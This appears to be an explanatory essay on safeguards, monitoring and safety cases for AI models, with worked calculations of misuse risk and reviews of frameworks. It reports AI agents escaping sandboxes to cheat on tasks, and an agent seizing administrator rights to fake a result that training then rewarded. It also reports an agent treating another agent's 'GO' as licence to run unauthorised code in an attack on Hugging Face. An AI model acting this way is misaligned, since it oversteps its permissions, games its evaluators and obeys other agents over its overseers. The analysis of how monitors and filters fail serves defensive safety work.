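The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, preferably by independent researchers. METR's own investigation shows that current practice is far from this. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions in advance, could redact non-public information, and gave METR no access to the main model. But it invited the investigators back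 twice and supplied much more data when they found gaps.

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For its stronger Astra models, it requires them for all tool use. OpenAI also paused one stage of training on its newest models while it improved security, and in August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. These measures apply the outer safeguards well before release, which makes sense if the danger starts when a model first gets tools.

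### What monitoring does well

Monitoring was still useful, because OpenAI's records showed that training had failed to prevent the behaviour and had in some cases rewarded it. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past runs and found that cheating and unauthorised probing of its systems had increased during training that helped to produce the research model.

In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site and give it a particular "updated" time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time directly. The training process rewarded this, so a developer who looked only at scores would have seen a success.

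The developer can use evidence like this to decide what to repair. OpenAI is now rewarding models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building training tasks that teach agents to distrust instructions from sources without authority and to stay within their original permissions when they find an exposed password. Such training may prevent harm where no monitor is running, including on customers' computers, but OpenAI will still need monitors to find out whether it has worked.

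Monitoring can prevent harm when an action can wait for review. A developer can let a coding agent edit files in a sandbox freely but require approval before it makes a payment, deletes data or connects to a new outside system. People can't approve every step of thousands of agents, so a second model may have to handle routine requests and pass doubtful ones to a person. The second model will make mistakes, and waiting slows the work, so the developer has to decide which actions are dangerous or irreversible enough to justify the delay.

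The approval also has to come from someone the agents can't imitate. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent was about to run unauthorised code but stopped, reasoning that the task didn't cover real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on.

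## Deciding whether the safeguards are enough, with a worked example

Every safeguard lets some harm through, so a vendor has to estimate how much gets past all of them and decide whether that is acceptable. The vendor should choose a specific harm and set a limit on it before seeing any test results.

A hypothetical model knows enough chemistry to help people make a dangerous synthetic drug at home. Each finished batch counts as one harm. The vendor decides that the model's benefits justify accepting up to 25 batches a year. People living near a home laboratory might choose a lower number, which is a good reason for the vendor to publish its limit.

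### Multiplying the miss rates

The expected number of batches is

attempts × chance that the model's ability suffices × miss rate of each safeguard.

Suppose that 1,000 people a year make a serious attempt, and that all of them can get past the model's refusals and would succeed with the unguarded model. On a closed API, the filter misses 5% of the attempts and account monitoring misses 20% of the rest, so 10 attempts get past both. The table applies the same calculation to the other settings.

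| Setting | Calculation | Batches a year |
|---|---|---|
| Closed API | 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning API | 1,000 × 0.44 × 0.50 × 0.20 | 44 |
| On-device | 700 × 0.05 + 300 | 335 |
| Open weights | 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 |
| Open weights, chemistry missing | 1,000 × 0.02 | 20 |

On the fine-tuning API, an audit misses 44% of hostile tuned models, roughly the rate in Egler and colleagues' best-known result. The filter misses 50% instead of 5% because some customers have trained the model to answer in forms the filter can't read. If a probe brought the filter's miss rate back to 5%, only 4.4 batches would get through, fewer than on the closed API, because attackers also have to pass the audit. But attackers choose the easiest route, so a vendor that offers both services should expect most of them to use the weaker one. Attackers can also resubmit, and three independent tries would get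 82% of them past the audit. With the filter still missing 50%, the number of batches getting through would then rise from 44 to 82.

The on-device figure of 335 assumes that 300 of the attackers can switch off the filter or get a copy from someone who has. The other 700 face the filter but no account monitoring. A phone-sized model might be capable enough in only 1% of attempts, which would reduce the figure to about 3.

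With open weights, neither outer safeguard applies. Leaving the relevant chemistry out of the training data could cut the success rate to 2%, and the resulting 20 batches are under the limit. That holds only while nobody restores the missing knowledge. If there is a 10% chance that somebody retrains the model and shares the result at the start of the year, the expected total is

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 118.

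To stay under 25, the developer would need that chance to be about 0.5% or less. No published experiment on tamper resistance supports that much confidence.

The method works less well for catastrophic harms. For a biological weapon, the limit might be one success in a thousand years. With 1,000 attempts a year, the combined safeguards could miss no more than one attempt in a million. Showing that directly would take about three million independent trials without a failure. A vendor would need other evidence, such as tests showing that even the unguarded model can't do the hard steps.

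### Safeguards that fail together

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers of defence but nobody says what a layer is worth. Multiplying the miss rates gives the right answer only if the layers fail independently. If monitoring misses 60% of what the filter missed, instead of 20%, the closed API lets through

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 30 batches,

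which is over the limit.

The vendor could easily overlook this. Suppose it tests monitoring on all 1,000 attempts, and monitoring misses 200, or 20%. The filter misses 50. If the two fail independently, about 10 attempts will get past both, but 30 could get past both and the results of the separate tests would be the same.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. For two safeguards with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, tested on the same inputs, the share that both miss is

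*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. In the example the square root is about 0.087, so a correlation of only 0.23 is enough to raise the joint miss rate from 1% to 3%. At worst, monitoring misses everything that the filter missed, and 50 batches get through.

Correlated failures are an old problem in engineering. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently by different people failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem, and two AI models with similar training may do so too.

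*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they happen, using 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent. When a judge was paired with a list of 174 fixed rules, only 1.3% got past both, about the rate expected if their failures were independent, even though the rules alone missed more than the judge did. A vendor with one AI monitor may therefore gain more from adding a simple rule list than from adding a second AI monitor.

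Lowering one layer's miss rate doesn't necessarily lower the combined miss rate either. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rule list's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that the old rules and three judges had all missed. None of the actions came from an attacker trying to beat these safeguards. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, so the near-independence may not hold under a deliberate attack.

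Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on small open models against attackers who did adapt. In every comparison precise enough to judge, multiplying the safeguards' separately measured miss rates underestimated the share of attacks that got through the full stack. The same method predicted a wrongful refusal rate of 60%, but the measured rate was 83%. Much of the correlation between the safeguards' misses came from some harmful requests being easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard.

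A miss rate also depends on the kind of attack. One classifier let through 3% of one kind and 19% of another. If the filter missed 19% instead of 5%, the closed API would let through 38 batches, even if monitoring failed independently of the filter. The practical remedy is to have a red team attack the complete system and count what gets through, then use the separate miss rates to work out which layer to fix.

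### Theft and forgotten routes

As in the earlier theft example, a 5% yearly chance that a thief publishes the weights raises the closed API's expected total from 10 to 59.5. To stay under 25, the vendor has to get that chance below about 1.5%, or make the stolen model less useful. Suppose that it leaves the chemistry out of the closed model too. The API then lets through 0.2 batches a year and a stolen copy 20, so the expected total is

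0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 20 ≈ 1.2.

The price is a model that is less useful to chemistry students and pharmacists.

Vendors also have to count routes that accidentally bypass the safeguards. If 2% of attempts reach the model through an interface with neither filter nor monitoring, the 20 batches from that interface plus 9.8 from the protected route exceed the limit. For example, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers didn't run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are easier to trace than anonymous customers, so the danger per chat was probably lower, but a miss rate measured on the public service wouldn't have accounted for those chats.

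### Writing the safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes cases based on the model's inability to cause a given harm from cases based on safeguards. Most safeguard-based cases no longer hold once the weights are public.

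Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a case for an invented assistant behind an API. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks on an attempt. Instead of a miss rate, the vendor measures how long a red team needs to get each harmful request answered. The expected damage in a year is

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

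where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage from each success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of succeeding after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The vendor then subtracts the damage that would happen without its model.

Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and can get ten a day from an unguarded model, so the job takes ten days. If getting past the safeguards adds half a day per answer, the job takes 60 days. If only a fifth of the people who would have spent ten days will spend 60, the safeguards have prevented four-fifths of the successes, even though every answer can still be obtained. Modeling the delay is more realistic than assuming a fixed miss rate, because attackers try again after a failure. But the vendor has to estimate how persistent criminals are, and Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain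 inputs.

Their case also covers the period after release, when the red team keeps working and the vendor promises to fix any problem or restrict access within a month of a warning. In their example simulation, risk crosses the limit three months after someone finds a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards, so a month is fast enough. A month would be far too slow for a harm that takes a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such harms as an open problem.

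A safety case should say what evidence would overturn it. For the invented drug model on a closed API, suppose that the vendor has good grounds to put the yearly chance of theft and publication at 1%. The expected total is then 19.9 batches, and the vendor could commit to restricting the model if

- a new red-team test shows that the filter misses more than 7.5% of attempts,
- monitoring misses more than 30% of what gets past the filter, or
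- a security review puts the chance of theft and publication above 1.5%.

Any one of these alone would bring the total to about 25. Smaller changes in two of them could do the same, so the vendor also has to recalculate the total regularly.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In this calculation, most of the protection on a closed API comes from safeguards outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most defenses against misuse have to be there anyway, because whether a request is harmful usually depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing email can be an ordinary message about a deadline, with the malicious content on a linked page that the model is never shown. The model could reliably refuse such requests only by refusing to write emails at all. Similarly, most of what a bioterrorist would ask is general biology, and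 a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

They allow exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. For nearly everything else they want defences outside the model, mainly at the point of attack, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They also see an advantage in closed models, because a vendor can look back over hundreds of requests from one account and the threat of suspension or prosecution may deter people.

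The argument gives good support to account monitoring on a closed API, but less to a filter that reads one exchange at a time, because the filter has little more information about the user's purpose than the model does. The vendor of a fine-tuning API has more context because it also sees the training data and can ask what the customer is building. Even an account's full history may not establish the user's purpose, as Anthropic's five biology cases showed.

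Once the model runs on hardware that the vendor can't observe, the argument that refusals are inadequate still holds, but it doesn't give the vendor a replacement for them. Defences at the point of attack are still possible. In the drug example, chemical suppliers could report suspicious orders. If that stopped half of all attempts, the number of batches in every row of the table would halve, which would still leave 500 for open weights. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that open and closed releases may not differ much in safety. For that to be true of the drug model, suppliers and police would have to stop at least 97.5% of attempts by themselves.

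Some safety in the weights doesn't depend on context. A model that never learned the chemistry can't help anyone with it, whether they are a criminal or a pharmacist. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that safety at the model level will fail legitimate users in this way, but a developer may reasonably accept that for a narrow enough subject.

Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to other failures. For instance, missing context can't explain the attack on Hugging Face, because many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some of the essay's evidence is also dated. It cites work that found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, a finding that would be hard to defend after GLM-5.3.

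*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, accepts many of its points but objects to its blanket claim, arguing that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. This view fits the worked example better than the essay's claim does.

### What rules and frameworks require

None of the three main documents here gives a vendor a number like 25 batches. They also treat open weights quite differently.

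Tse and colleagues wrote their November 2026 framework specifically for open weights. It sorts models into three zones:

- Green: the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies that someone has stripped of safeguards or retrained for harm. The developer may publish the weights.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms. The developer releases the model in stages, to approved users, or through an API while it evaluates the weights.
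- Red: the model has crossed a line set for a particular danger, such as biological threats. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only the wider world can respond. The green zone's condition about altered copies is the most useful part, because a developer can't meet it by testing only the version it plans to publish. The developer chooses a zone by making an overall judgment about where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones.

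Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers a vendor of closed models. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and is still current, according to the policy page Anthropic (2026) updated on December 2. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that neither use of their products nor theft of the weights will make catastrophic harm by individuals and small teams significantly more likely. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4.

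These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally. For the first group, it plans to keep its own protections at least as strong as they are now, including classifiers no weaker than its first Constitutional Classifiers. It expects to meet the recommended standard but doesn't guarantee that it will. An earlier version of the policy committed the company to keeping risk at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did.

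The policy has no separate terms for open weights. The same standard would be much harder to meet for a published model, because the developer's argument could not rely on filters, bans or secrecy.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how providers can comply with the AI Act. According to Tse and colleagues, providers of openly licensed models that pose systemic risk must still evaluate them, run adversarial tests, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. In their summary, they mention no stricter limit for open weights. A developer that can't see how people use its model will find it harder to report incidents. Under the code, a company that modifies a model can also become its provider if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

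In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with the code and with California's law on frontier AI. But Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly required transparency about weapons and cyber risks rather than prescribing technical measures. For now, vendors largely set their own limits and judge their own evidence.

### Signs of a weak safety case

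Someone judging a vendor's safety case can look for several common faults.

- The tests covered the wrong version, such as a filtered model when people can download the weights.
- The vendor multiplied miss rates without testing the layers on the same attacks, or measured them only against attacks that never adapted.
- There is no plan for theft. Even Clymer and colleagues' careful example says only that no outsider seems likely to be motivated and able to remove the safeguards. A thief with the weights could do it.
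- The case counts a warning as a catch. In Yang's study, five conclusions reversed depending on whether an action that a safeguard had passed to a human reviewer counted as stopped. If nobody reads the warnings in time, it wasn't.
- The conclusion depends on one optimistic estimate. If the filter's miss rate could plausibly be 5% or 10%, and monitoring's 20% or 60%, the closed API lets through anything from 10 to 60 batches, and the vendor doesn't yet know whether it meets a limit of 25.
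- Nothing in the case could overturn it, or nobody has the job of acting when something does.
- Only the vendor has reviewed it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the company's regular risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside review can find real problems. The February 2026 report argued that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. The risk may still have been very low, but readers couldn't establish that from Anthropic's argument.
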